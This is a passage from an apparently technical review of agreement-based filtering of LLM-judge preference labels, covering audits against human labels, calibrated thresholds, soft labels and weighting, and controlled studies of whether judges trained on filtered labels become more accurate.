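The developer can compare the topics and lengths of kept and rejected pairs across the whole pool without annotators. If the filter drops a third of the pairs overall but two thirds of the coding pairs, the developer can generate more coding pairs. The developer should also check whether the wrong labels that survived tend to favor the longer response. If 13 of the 16 do, that suggests a length bias that the filter cannot detect, because 13 or more would favor the longer response only about 1% of the time if each error were equally likely to favor either one.

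To measure difficulty, the developer can record how often the annotators disagree and how long they take. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduces the SAGE test suite, graduate-level annotators took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from models of very different ability and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. At that pace, three labels for each of 400 pairs would take roughly 150 to 210 hours. Those answers were long, so many audits will take less time, but human time is still the main expense.

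Human labels contain mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that treating them as the truth measures a judge's agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy, and that known human error rates allow a correction. If the annotators' majority is wrong on a share h of pairs, independently of the judge's errors, an audit of labels with a true error rate of e will measure a rate of e + h − 2eh. With a measured rate of 8% and h = 5%, the true rate would be about 3.3%. The correction fails when annotators and judges make the same mistakes, for example because both favor confident answers, and the true rate may then be higher than the measured one.

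### Setting a threshold from human labels

The same kind of sample can set the filter's threshold. The developer records how strongly the referees agreed on each labeled pair, counts the errors at each level of agreement, and picks the loosest rule that meets a target. Here is an invented example with 500 labeled pairs, five votes per pair and a target error rate of 10%:

| Rule | Pairs that pass | Wrong labels | Observed rate | Upper bound, 90% confidence |
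|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 220 | 11 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| At least four of five | 350 | 32 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| At least three of five | 500 | 85 | 17.0% | 19.4% |

The observed rate for four of five, 9.1%, meets the target, but the upper bound shows that the true rate could well exceed 10%. A cautious developer would require five of five or collect more labels. If the observed rate stayed the same, bringing the bound for four of five below the target would take nearly 2,000 passing pairs.

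*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this idea to guarantee a judge's level of agreement with humans. The developer chooses a maximum error rate α and a tolerated chance of failure δ. Calibration starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step while the upper bound on the error rate stays below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least 1 − α of the pairs it accepts.

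Jung and colleagues measure agreement using a single model, a method they call simulated annotators. The model judges each pair five times, each time with five examples of a different human annotator's preferences in the prompt, and they average the resulting probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.217 to 0.095. The error still fell to 0.113 when they assigned random preferences to the examples, so most of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating people. A developer can vary the prompt without any record of annotators' past preferences.

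The upper bound made a large difference in tests on pairs of summaries. The target was 90% agreement, and each of the 1,000 runs used a random split with 500 labeled pairs for calibration. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold by the observed agreement rate accepted 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. The full method, which also used two cheaper judges, accepted 55.7% and met the target in 90.8%.

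Jung and colleagues also collected three to five human labels per pair, including pairs the judges had declined to label, and measured the share that went to the more popular response. It averaged 0.902 on the pairs the judges evaluated and 0.815 on those where they abstained, so the judges abstained on pairs that people also found harder to agree on. The two groups of pairs barely differed in the relative length of the responses or in how many words the two responses shared, so the judges were not simply avoiding pairs that looked alike. But 0.815 is well above the 0.69 to 0.75 that three to five people choosing at random would produce, so many of the abstained pairs probably had a winner that most people could see.

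Newer methods accept more pairs but give a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge the two responses in both orders and averages its probability of preferring response A. If that is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second, the average is 0.65, which counts as an uncertain verdict. A threshold that accepts m calibration pairs is allowed if at most αm − 1 of them are errors. In the table above, the four-of-five threshold has 32 errors and is allowed 34, so it passes, although it failed the stricter test. *SCOPE* limits the error rate on average over many possible calibration samples, whereas *Trust or Escalate* limits the risk that one particular sample misleads the developer. Someone who calibrates once and trains an expensive model on the result has good reason to prefer the stricter test.

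A guarantee can limit the error rate among all pairs or only among the pairs the filter keeps. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) counts an abstention as a pair without an error, so its limit applies to wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs. If a filter keeps half the pairs, a 10% limit on this rate allows up to 20% of the kept labels to be wrong.

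These guarantees assume that the calibration pairs resemble the pairs the filter will process. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* held when the calibration pairs came from different models than the test pairs, but a new judge version or a new kind of prompt is a reason to recalibrate. *SCOPE* left out pairs that humans had called ties, so its guarantee doesn't cover them. The audit should use fresh pairs, because the error rate on the pairs used to set the threshold tends to be too low.

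### More agreement without better labels

Collecting human labels is slow, and a faster alternative is to adjust the judges' instructions until they agree more often. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five judges from three companies. For each scoring guide, or rubric, they found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite them. They used no human labels. A control version received the same kind of edits to an equal number of other clauses.

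On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the rewriting raised the agreement score between judges from 0.577 to 0.646, a gain of 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The judges' agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Editing other clauses barely affected agreement between the judges. It left them 0.022 closer to the experts than the targeted edits did, but that difference could be due to chance. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance.

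This is probably because an unclear clause has several readings, and once the editing model picks one, all the judges apply it, even if the experts meant another. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

The judges in this study scored single texts instead of comparing pairs, but the risk for a filter is the same. Clearer-sounding instructions, more similar judges and a lower temperature can all raise the share of pairs kept without making any label more accurate. A developer who picks the setup with the highest agreement may even select for shared errors. Agreement is useful for deciding which pairs to keep once the setup is fixed, but setups should be compared by the error rate among the pairs they keep, measured against human labels.

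Reading the judges' reasons can also reveal errors that the judges share. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a criterion that fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had done so but still passed it. GPT-6 Luna passed it too, so an agreement filter would have kept the wrong label.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

In some rejected pairs, one response is better but a judge missed it, and human review can correct the label. In others, both responses are good but suit different readers, so there is no correct label for further review to find.

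Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call a judgment subjective when it has no single objectively correct answer, and stress that disagreement alone does not prove subjectivity. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and all verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges agreed on how the plans differed but weighted those differences differently. They split 11 to 8 on the winner, but all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 with a stable verdict found the other more insightful.

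Agreement was much lower on questions of fact. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. This suggests asking the judges separately which response in a rejected pair is more correct. If they disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake, and the pair is worth checking. If they agree that both are correct but still pick different winners, the dispute is more likely about taste.

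*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction for human ratings. It removes pairs whose ratings contradict the stated preference, but keeps pairs where annotators agree on the winner and differ on how good each response is.

Human disagreement also limits how precisely an audit can measure errors. The SAGE study had 20 people compare answers to 50 questions. Different people saw each pair in the two orders, and their verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures combine order effects with differences between people, so they should not be compared directly with a model's own flip rate. If every pair had a right answer and people erred independently, the figures would imply that one annotator is wrong on about 8% of the easy pairs and 21% of the hard ones. Measured against one annotator, even a perfect judge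 would then appear to mislabel about a fifth of the hard pairs. Using the majority vote of three annotators would lower the annotation error rates to about 2% and 11%, but only where a right answer exists.

The developer should recruit annotators whose preferences the new judge is supposed to learn, because labels can depend on who gives them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two groups who labeled the same items and finds substantial disagreement between them, even on items where each group was unanimous.

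Comparing judges with humans on contested items can also mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed three sets of human ratings from software engineering. On commit messages, which describe changes to code, six raters differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 45% to 50% of items. On code summaries, all three raters gave different scores for only 3% to 12% of items.

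Picking items because certain raters disagree on them guarantees that those raters will look unreliable, and anyone who had no part in the selection will look better. This is why GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge adequacy much better than people did on the contested summaries, where it agreed with the median human score far more than one rater agreed with the others. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and let the remaining raters determine which summaries were contested, that person had a similar lead.

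The same thing happens when a developer tries a new judge on rejected pairs. In the report's example with three judges, the judges are right on average on only 57% of the pairs they split on, because at least one of them must be wrong on each. A fourth judge of the same quality would be right on 71% of those pairs, which is also the original majority's accuracy on them. A stronger judge therefore has to beat 71%, not 57%, to be worth its price.

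### What a judge loses without contested pairs

A filter that removes every contested pair leaves the new judge few close comparisons to learn from, but some uses involve mostly close comparisons. For example, when a developer samples several responses from one model and asks a judge to pick the best, the responses are often close in quality. The SAGE study built its hard pairs this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.0% of them, compared with 7.2% of the easy pairs. A judge trained only on clear cases also has no examples from which to learn to express uncertainty, and it may learn to apply the referees' shared priorities as if they were the only reasonable ones.

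Requiring strict agreement can also leave very little data. When six raters scored how well commit messages describe a change, all six gave the same score on only 8.5% of items. Instead of discarding contested items, He et al. give them less weight in their evaluation score. In the ratings of how well the messages explain the reason for a change, highly contested items make up half of the total but receive 17% of the weight.

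There are still good reasons to remove contested pairs. If 40% of their labels are wrong, each label is worth only 4% of a clean one by the (1 − 2e)² rule, but takes as much compute to train on. Where the dispute is about taste, a hard label trains the judge to treat one reasonable preference as a mistake. The developer can also supply close comparisons in other ways, such as by building pairs with a known error in one response.

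A judge can also be taught how to weigh attributes separately, with few labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and used human or benchmark labels to learn how much each attribute should count. With all the training labels, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a smaller test on three datasets, the gains leveled off after 128 to 256 labels. This favors a compromise in which contested pairs are removed from the main training set and people label a few hundred of them, so that the judge learns the intended priorities from people rather than from whichever model judge prevailed.

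### Routes for rejected pairs

Human review suits pairs that probably have a right answer. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use two judges to decide which pairs need it. Their training pairs teach a model whose instructions to follow when, say, a user contradicts the developer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave a sampled pair four scores from 1 to 5 and said whether to keep it:

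| Outcome | Training pairs | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Both say keep, and every score is at least 3 | Both say keep, and every score is at least 4 |
| Human review | The judges disagree about keeping it | The judges disagree, or a score is borderline |
| Discard | Both say discard, or any score is 1 | Any score is below 3 |

The stricter rule for test scenarios makes sense, because a bad test item distorts every later comparison. The rule for training pairs, however, doesn't cover a pair that both judges would keep but that one of them scores 2 on some point. Sending such pairs to review would close this gap. Bolliger and Jäger also applied the training rule to only 15% of their training pairs, so it served as a spot check.

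*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to run the review. Two models checked news summaries for unsupported claims. When the models and the dataset's original label did not all agree, two people reviewed the case independently and then discussed any disagreement. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority of all five. The reviewers agreed on 83% to 88% of cases before discussion. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other.

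Those percentages probably overstate how well the models did, because the reviewers saw the models' labels and reasons before deciding. Also, if the two reviewers still disagree in the final vote, their votes cancel out, and the three labels that caused the conflict decide the case. A developer can keep the useful parts of the design by having reviewers decide blind before reading the models' reasons, and by having a third person break ties. The reviewers never saw cases where all three original labels agreed, so reviewing conflicts cannot replace an audit of kept pairs.

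Having a stronger model judge the rejected pairs costs less than having a person do it. *Trust or Escalate* starts with a cheap judge and moves to a more expensive one only when the first judge's confidence falls below a threshold, which is calibrated for each stage. In one test with a target of 85% agreement, the most expensive judge decided only 17.5% of the accepted pairs. When a judge lacks facts, more information can help more than a larger model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an uncertain judge search the web and try again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure.

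A tie label is right when people also see no winner, and the audit can check this for each type of rejected pair. If annotators mostly choose "tie" where the referees return a tie in both orders, the developer can use those pairs to teach a new judge about ties. Pairs whose verdict flipped with the order need a separate check, because one response in them is often better.

Soft labels replace the winner with a probability. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a tie counts as half a vote for each response, so three votes for A, one for B and one tie give A a probability p of 0.7. If Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, training minimises

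−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), or 0.85 for p = 0.7. A hard label would instead keep pushing the scores apart. The difficulty is that judges' votes are not human probabilities. Five votes from one referee may all repeat the same mistake. The audit offers a better number: if people prefer the majority's choice on 68% of the pairs with four votes to one, the target for those pairs should be 0.68. Even good soft labels may disappoint, since *ResponseRank* (2025) found them hard to use effectively although its labels reflected agreement among annotators.

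Lowering the weight of rejected pairs is simpler, and the audit can set the weight. If errors are random, the best weight for a group is proportional to 1 − 2e. In the audited pool, that is 0.84 for kept pairs and 0.36 for rejected ones, so a rejected pair should count 0.43 times as much as a kept one:

| Treatment of the 4,000 rejected pairs | Worth of the training set in clean labels |
|---|---|
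| Keep at full weight | 4,199 |
| Drop | 4,234 |
| Keep at 0.43 of full weight | 4,752 |

The weighted set is worth 12% more than the filtered one and needs no further calls or human labels, though training on the extra pairs takes more compute. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on filtered preferences, also warns that not all discarded pairs are wrong or useless. The calculation, like the (1 − 2e)² rule, assumes that errors are random. If most of the wrong labels among the rejected pairs favor longer answers, for example, the developer should relabel those pairs or drop them.

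## Do judges trained on filtered labels get better?

An audit can show that a filter keeps better labels than it rejects, but not that a judge trained on the kept labels makes better decisions. Few experiments test this cleanly, because most compare the filtered set with only one alternative or measure how consistent the new judge is instead of how often it is right.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the developer trains the same base model with the same settings on three sets: the full set, the filtered set, and a random subset of the full set, equal in size to the filtered one. Comparing the results from the filtered and full sets shows whether to filter. The random subset shows whether a gain came from choosing particular labels or merely from training on fewer of them. With the same number of passes over the data, a smaller set means fewer training updates, which can help a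 model that would otherwise overfit.

Comparing the filtered set with only the full set, or with only a random subset of the same size, can mislead. In the earlier example of a moderate filter, the 4,500 pairs it kept were worth 3,175 clean labels by the (1 − 2e)² rule, while the full set of 10,000 was worth 2,500 and a random 4,500 pairs would be worth 1,125. The filtered set is therefore worth nearly three times as much as the random subset, but a developer who already has all 10,000 labels would gain 27% by filtering them.

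The test set has to be unfiltered, with labels from people or from known answers. In the earlier example with clear and close pairs, each referee is right 84.5% of the time. If the developer also runs the test set through the unanimity filter with three referees, close pairs fall from 30% of the set to about 12%, and a judge of the same quality as the referees scores 91%. If the same referees also label the test set, the new judge gets credit for copying their mistakes.

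The test set also has to be large. If two trained judges give different verdicts on 15% of n test pairs, the 95% margin on the difference in their accuracy is about

1.96 × √(0.15/n)

which is 1.5 percentage points for 2,500 pairs. Narrowing it to one point takes about 5,800. This covers only chance in the choice of test pairs. Training varies from run to run as well, so a small difference between two single runs means little.

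### Fewer cycles, similar accuracy

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. It collected responses from 14 models to each question in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and used a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, to compare every pair of responses in both orders. Its filter looks for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking of the three responses fits all three verdicts, but the cycle alone isn't enough to tell which verdict is wrong.

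The filter counts how many comparisons each response wins. Within a group of responses linked by cycles, it keeps a verdict only if the preferred response has more wins than the other. Suppose a referee ranks five responses in order from A to E, except that it prefers E to A. A and B then have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. The filter drops the verdict for E over A because E has fewer wins. It also drops two sound verdicts, A over B and D over E, because it treats equal wins as a tie. It keeps the other seven of the ten verdicts.

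The method also differs from the swap check in how it handles pairs whose verdict changes with the order. The swap check drops both examples. This filter compares the number of wins, and if A has more than B, it keeps the example in which A won and drops the one in which B won. This saves data but can introduce a bias. When a referee flips because it favors whichever response comes first, the remaining example always has the winner in first position. Developers who use this method should check how often the first response wins in the filtered set, and rebalance the set if necessary.

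The filter kept about 80% of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the full set, on the filtered set, and on a set from which they had removed 20% at random. They did this separately for five groups of questions, and the averages are:

| | Before training | Full set | Random 80% | Filtered 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses caught in cycles | 81.5% | 59.9% | 60.1% | 46.7% |
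| Agreement with human labels | – | 66.5% | – | 67.1% |

In the first row, which has a proper control, removing the verdicts behind the cycles lowered the share of cycles by 13 points, while removing verdicts at random left it unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell by a similar amount, from 58.9% on the full set to 43.0% on the filtered one. But the filter selects for an absence of cycles, so a judge that imitates the filtered verdicts should produce fewer of them. A judge can also avoid cycles without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer response.

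The second row shows a 0.6-point gain in accuracy, measured on about 2,500 human labels. The gain ranged from zero to 1.2 points across the five groups, so filtering never reduced accuracy, but even the largest gain is within the 1.5-point margin above. The row omits the random-subset judges, which would have been the most useful comparison. Qwen2.5-Max, the teacher, agreed with the human labels 68.9% of the time, slightly more than the new judges did on average.

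We should expect a small gain given the quality of the labels. Three annotators reviewed 500 kept and 500 discarded verdicts. The kept verdicts matched the human majority 80.6% of the time, and the discarded ones matched it 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. If filtering keeps 80% of the verdicts, the full set would have an error rate of about 25% and the filtered set 19%. The filtered set is then equivalent to having 23% more data than the full set, by the (1 − 2e)² rule, and 23% more data rarely changes a fine-tuned model much.

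The discarded verdicts also came from pairs whose responses shared more wording, which suggests that the filter mainly removed close comparisons. Judges trained on the filtered set spread the models in a benchmark further apart, raising the standard deviation of win rates by 1.5 to 3.9 points, which Yu and colleagues count as a further success. A wider spread makes a ranking look more decisive, but a judge's strong bias toward length or style would also widen the spread.

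### Similar wording is not the same as agreement

Two methods from another research group choose training examples by how similar the texts are to each other. One of them, ConsJudge (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Judge as A Judge*), trains a judge for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and several candidate responses, and picks the best and worst responses. It does this eight times per question, each time with a prompt that stresses a different mix of four criteria: hallucination, completeness, coherence, and agreement in meaning with the reference.

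A second model, called an embedding model, turns each of the eight judgments into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score of judgment i is its average cosine similarity to all k judgments:

Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the vector of judgment i. The judgment with the highest score becomes the chosen text in a DPO pair and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected text.

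This differs from counting verdicts because the vectors represent the whole text, including the reasons. Suppose three of five judgments favor response A and two favor response B. The three for A give different reasons, so their similarity is only 0.70. The two for B are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.98, and the similarity between a judgment for A and one for B is 0.75. Each judgment for A then scores 0.78 and each judgment for B scores 0.85, so the method trains the judge to favor B, although a majority vote would pick A. When all the judgments reach the same verdict, the method still labels one text chosen and another rejected, and the judge learns only about wording and reasons.

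The method also never drops a question because its eight judgments disagree, so all 73,831 training questions can contribute a pair. It chooses between judgments on the same question, so it has no retention rate to compare with those of the other filters.

As a control, Liu and colleagues picked the chosen and rejected judgments at random. They tested each judge by having it pick one of several answers written by a small model and checking whether that answer was correct. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, accuracy was 52.3% when the training judgments were chosen by similarity and 50.5% when they were chosen at random. With Qwen2.5-14B, it was 53.6% and 53.3%. The larger judge gained almost nothing, possibly because it had less to learn about comparing answers with a reference. Both judges could see the reference answer during the test, and without it their accuracy fell to 41.1% and 46.6%. The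 results are therefore weak evidence about judges that have to work without a reference.

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces the second method, Genii, which trains a judge without using judgments. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B each write five answers to an instruction. Each answer's score is its average similarity to the other two models' answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a DPO pair, and all three models train on these pairs. The idea is that a model that writes better answers will also judge better.

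Genii has a random control too, in which the chosen and rejected answers are random picks. Averaged over five benchmarks with known preferences, the accuracy of the three models as judges was:

| Judge | Untrained | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 63.5% | 66.7% |

Similarity clearly helped two of the three judges. For Llama, random pairs did better on three of the five benchmarks and on average, so the method's benefit depends on the model.

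The random control also reproduced much of Genii's reduction in bias for Qwen, but not for Gemma. Liu and colleagues measured how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. For Qwen, this rate averaged 65.5% across three question sets and fell to 50.6% with Genii. It fell to 54.0% with random pairs, so about three quarters of the reduction did not require choosing pairs by similarity. For Gemma, the rate fell from 39.8% to 34.7% with Genii but rose to 45.7% with random pairs.

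These controls are weaker than the random subset in a fair test. The labels in a random subset of ordinary judge labels are still mostly right. When a developer assigns "chosen" and "rejected" at random, the better text is equally likely to get either label, so the pairs carry no information about quality. Beating that control shows that similarity to other texts is a better guide than chance, but not that the method beats training on the judge's unfiltered labels.

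Genii gives another example of consistency improving with little gain in accuracy. On 200 questions from RewardBench, untrained Llama was right 74% of the time when the better response came first and 30% of the time when it came second. After training, the figures were 58% and 57%. The position bias had almost disappeared, but Llama's accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%.

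### Better judges as a source of rewards

Developers usually want a good judge in order to train something else with it, and Liu and colleagues tested ConsJudge in that role. They had each judge choose the best and worst of several answers, trained an answering model on those choices with DPO, and averaged its scores over six question-answering and dialogue tasks:

| Answering model | Judge model | Untrained judge | Judge trained on a larger model's labels | ConsJudge |
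|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.4B | Llama-3-8B | 60.8 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | Qwen2.5-14B | 60.7 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 63.6 | 64.2 | 65.7 |

ConsJudge led in all three cases, by 0.2 to 2.1 points over the untrained judge. The judge in the middle column was trained on labels from GLM-4-plus, a much larger model, and did worse than the untrained judge in two cases. Using labels from a stronger model is therefore not a reliable substitute for checking them. The comparison leaves out the judge trained on randomly chosen judgments, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from choosing by similarity and how much from DPO training itself.

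### Wrong labels or hard pairs

Filters based on agreement remove wrong labels and hard pairs together, so either change could explain why a judge improves after filtering.

An experiment in *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it is to separate the two. Their software generates pairs of conversations about a reference document and plants one flaw, such as a contradiction or an unnecessary refusal, in one turn of one conversation in each pair. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Tang and colleagues ran 21 judges on the pairs and gave each pair a difficulty rating, which is high when few judges, or only the strongest, get it right.

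They sorted the pairs by difficulty, drew 100 from the hardest fifth, 100 from the next fifth and 100 from the remaining three fifths, and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each set. They then tested the three judges on separate pairs that people had checked. The judge trained on the easiest pairs scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest, and the judge trained on the middle set scored in between.

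Tang and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels among the hardest pairs. People checked 120 random pairs and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the harder pairs. If all 17 had been in the hardest fifth (about 24 pairs), roughly 70% of that fifth would have had faulty labels. The true share must be lower, but it could easily be high enough to harm training.

Difficulty could also explain the result. A hundred examples may be too few for a small model to learn from subtle flaws, even when every label is right. The test set also favored the easier training pairs, because removing the 17 faulty pairs left mainly easy and mid-range ones. Isolating the effect of wrong labels would require holding difficulty constant, for example by corrupting a known share of the labels on the easy pairs, or by having people correct the labels on the hard pairs and training again.

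The design gets several things right. The three sets are the same size, the base model and settings are the same, and the test labels come from outside the filter. But it lacks a random sample from all difficulty levels and a run on the full set, so it can't show whether dropping the hardest fifth would work better than keeping everything.

The difficulty rating also uses information that most filters lack, because it compares the judges' answers with a flaw that the generator planted. If every judge makes the same mistake on a pair, the pair counts as very hard, and Tang and colleagues remove it. A filter based only on agreement would rate the same pair as very easy and keep it.

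### Filtering data for models that answer users

Developers also train assistants on filtered preference pairs without first training a judge. The results are indirect evidence about judges, because an assistant's benchmark scores depend on the topics the data covers as well as on label accuracy.

In the largest study of this kind, *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In the four general-purpose datasets, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. This output-consistency check compares the original labeler with the reward model, but it doesn't show which is wrong when they disagree.

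Djuhera and colleagues first kept a pair only if the reward model agreed with the label, another model rated the prompt as good or excellent, the prompt was not very easy, and the chosen response scored above a set threshold. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. This version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and on following precise instructions, so they added pairs for mathematics and code. They then added a few thousand pairs that involved seeking information or reasoning, accepting prompts of average quality for these.

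They trained eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows the average change in score relative to TuluDPO, over 14 benchmarks:

| Training set | Pairs | Average change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | 170,000 | +0.2 points | 6 of 8 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | +1.3 points | 8 of 8 |
| Final version, UltraMix | 190,000 | +1.6 points | 8 of 8 |

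The first row is the fairest measure of the filter, because the later versions also contain pairs added to repair its weaknesses. The filtered set has 100,000 fewer pairs, which saves training time, but models trained on it did only about as well as those trained on the full set. Most of the later gain came with the extra mathematics and code pairs, even though the filter had already raised the share of both topics. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of pairs on these topics matters more than their share, so a developer who compares the topics of kept and rejected pairs should look at counts as well as percentages.

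The last two rows probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because Djuhera and colleagues chose the additions after seeing results on these same benchmarks. The final version also takes 19% of its pairs from the other four datasets, and that variety may account for some of the improvement. The main comparison doesn't include a random set of 190,000 pairs, either from TuluDPO alone or from all five datasets, to show how much the filter contributed. In further runs, filtering by prompt quality, reward or topic alone worked less well than combining them.

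### Training for consistency instead of filtering

Filtering discards the labels on which a judge's signals conflict, but it doesn't change the judge. The alternative is to train the judge until its signals agree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called SCIR, in which the same model answers users and labels its own training pairs.

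SCIR gets two opinions from this one model. For the first, the model acts as a judge and says which of two responses is better, with its answer averaged over two prompts and both presentation orders. The second is the implicit reward that DPO defines for each response y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. The reward is high if training has made the response more likely. In an ordinary self-rewarding model, where the judge scores each response separately, Zhou and colleagues found that the two opinions conflicted on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance. An agreement filter would therefore discard about half the pairs in that setting.

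SCIR's filter keeps a pair for training only if the implicit reward and the judge both favor the same response. Its consistency loss uses the probabilities they assign. Suppose the implicit reward gives response A a 90% chance of being better and the judge gives it 60%. Because 90% is above a threshold of 70%, the loss treats it as a fixed target and pulls the judge's 60% toward it. The judge's 60% is below the threshold, so the loss doesn't pull the 90% toward it. Another term rewards confident predictions, since otherwise the two could agree by both settling at 50%.

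An ablation compares the two approaches on the same pairs. Starting from a Mistral-7B model that had already completed two rounds of SCIR, Zhou and colleagues ran a third round with one component or the other removed. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, adjusted for the length of the responses:

| Third round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before the round | 18.5% |
| Consistency loss without preference training on agreed pairs | 22.4% |
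| Preference training on agreed pairs without consistency loss | 22.7% |
| Both | 24.9% |

Each component alone added about four points and the two together added six, so their benefits partly overlap. The differences between the last three rows are uncertain, because a win rate near 23% on 805 prompts has a margin of error of about three points either way. The table also has no row for preference training on unfiltered pairs, so the filter's own contribution is unknown.

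Over all three rounds, SCIR raised the win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while self-rewarding with a plain judge stayed below 13%. That difference is much larger, but it doesn't measure the effect of filtering because it reflects several changes, including a different way of labeling, a correction for length and the consistency loss.

Unlike filtering, training for consistency can make agreement less informative, because agreement is useful evidence only as long as the two opinions can err separately. If the implicit reward is confidently wrong in the example above, the loss trains the judge to make the same mistake, and the pair then passes the filter. Zhou and colleagues checked for this on RewardBench. Labels on which both opinions agreed were more accurate than either opinion alone, and for the stronger of their two starting models, the accuracy of these agreed labels kept rising with further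 training. In their case, the opinions did not simply converge on shared errors. Others who train for consistency should run the same check, because the agreement rate will rise even if the opinions do converge on shared errors.

Developers can treat presentation order the same way. When a pair has a known answer, they can reward the judge in training only if it picks the better response in both orders. A swap filter would discard the pairs on which the judge flips, but this method uses them to train the judge against order bias. The known answers are necessary because a judge could earn a reward based only on consistency by always choosing the longer response.

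### Which comparisons have the right controls

The six studies differ in what they train and in which parts of a fair test their main comparisons include:

| Study | Trains | Full unfiltered set | Random set of the same size | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, ELSPR | Judge | Yes | Yes, but only for cycles | Cycles, human labels |
| Liu and colleagues, ConsJudge | Judge that sees the reference answer | No | Random choice of winner instead | Correct answers selected |
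| Liu and colleagues, Genii | Judge, by way of its own answers | No | Random choice of winner instead | Benchmark preferences |
| Tang and colleagues, RankJudge | Judge | No | Equal sets by difficulty, none random | Planted flaws identified |
| Djuhera and colleagues, UltraMix | Assistant | Yes | No | 14 benchmarks |
| Zhou and colleagues, SCIR | Assistant | No | No | Win rate |

In the controlled results, removing the verdicts behind preference cycles makes a new judge more consistent, while removing the same number at random does not. Choosing training texts by their similarity to others also usually works better than choosing at random, although it made one of the five judges slightly worse and barely helped another.

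None of the six papers compares the accuracy of judges trained on filtered labels, on the full set, and on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. The case that agreement filtering makes judges more accurate therefore rests mainly on audits of the labels and the arithmetic of label noise, both of which point to modest gains. The missing comparison would take little extra work for ELSPR, because Yu and colleagues have already trained judges on the random subsets and would only need to score them on the 2,500 human labels.

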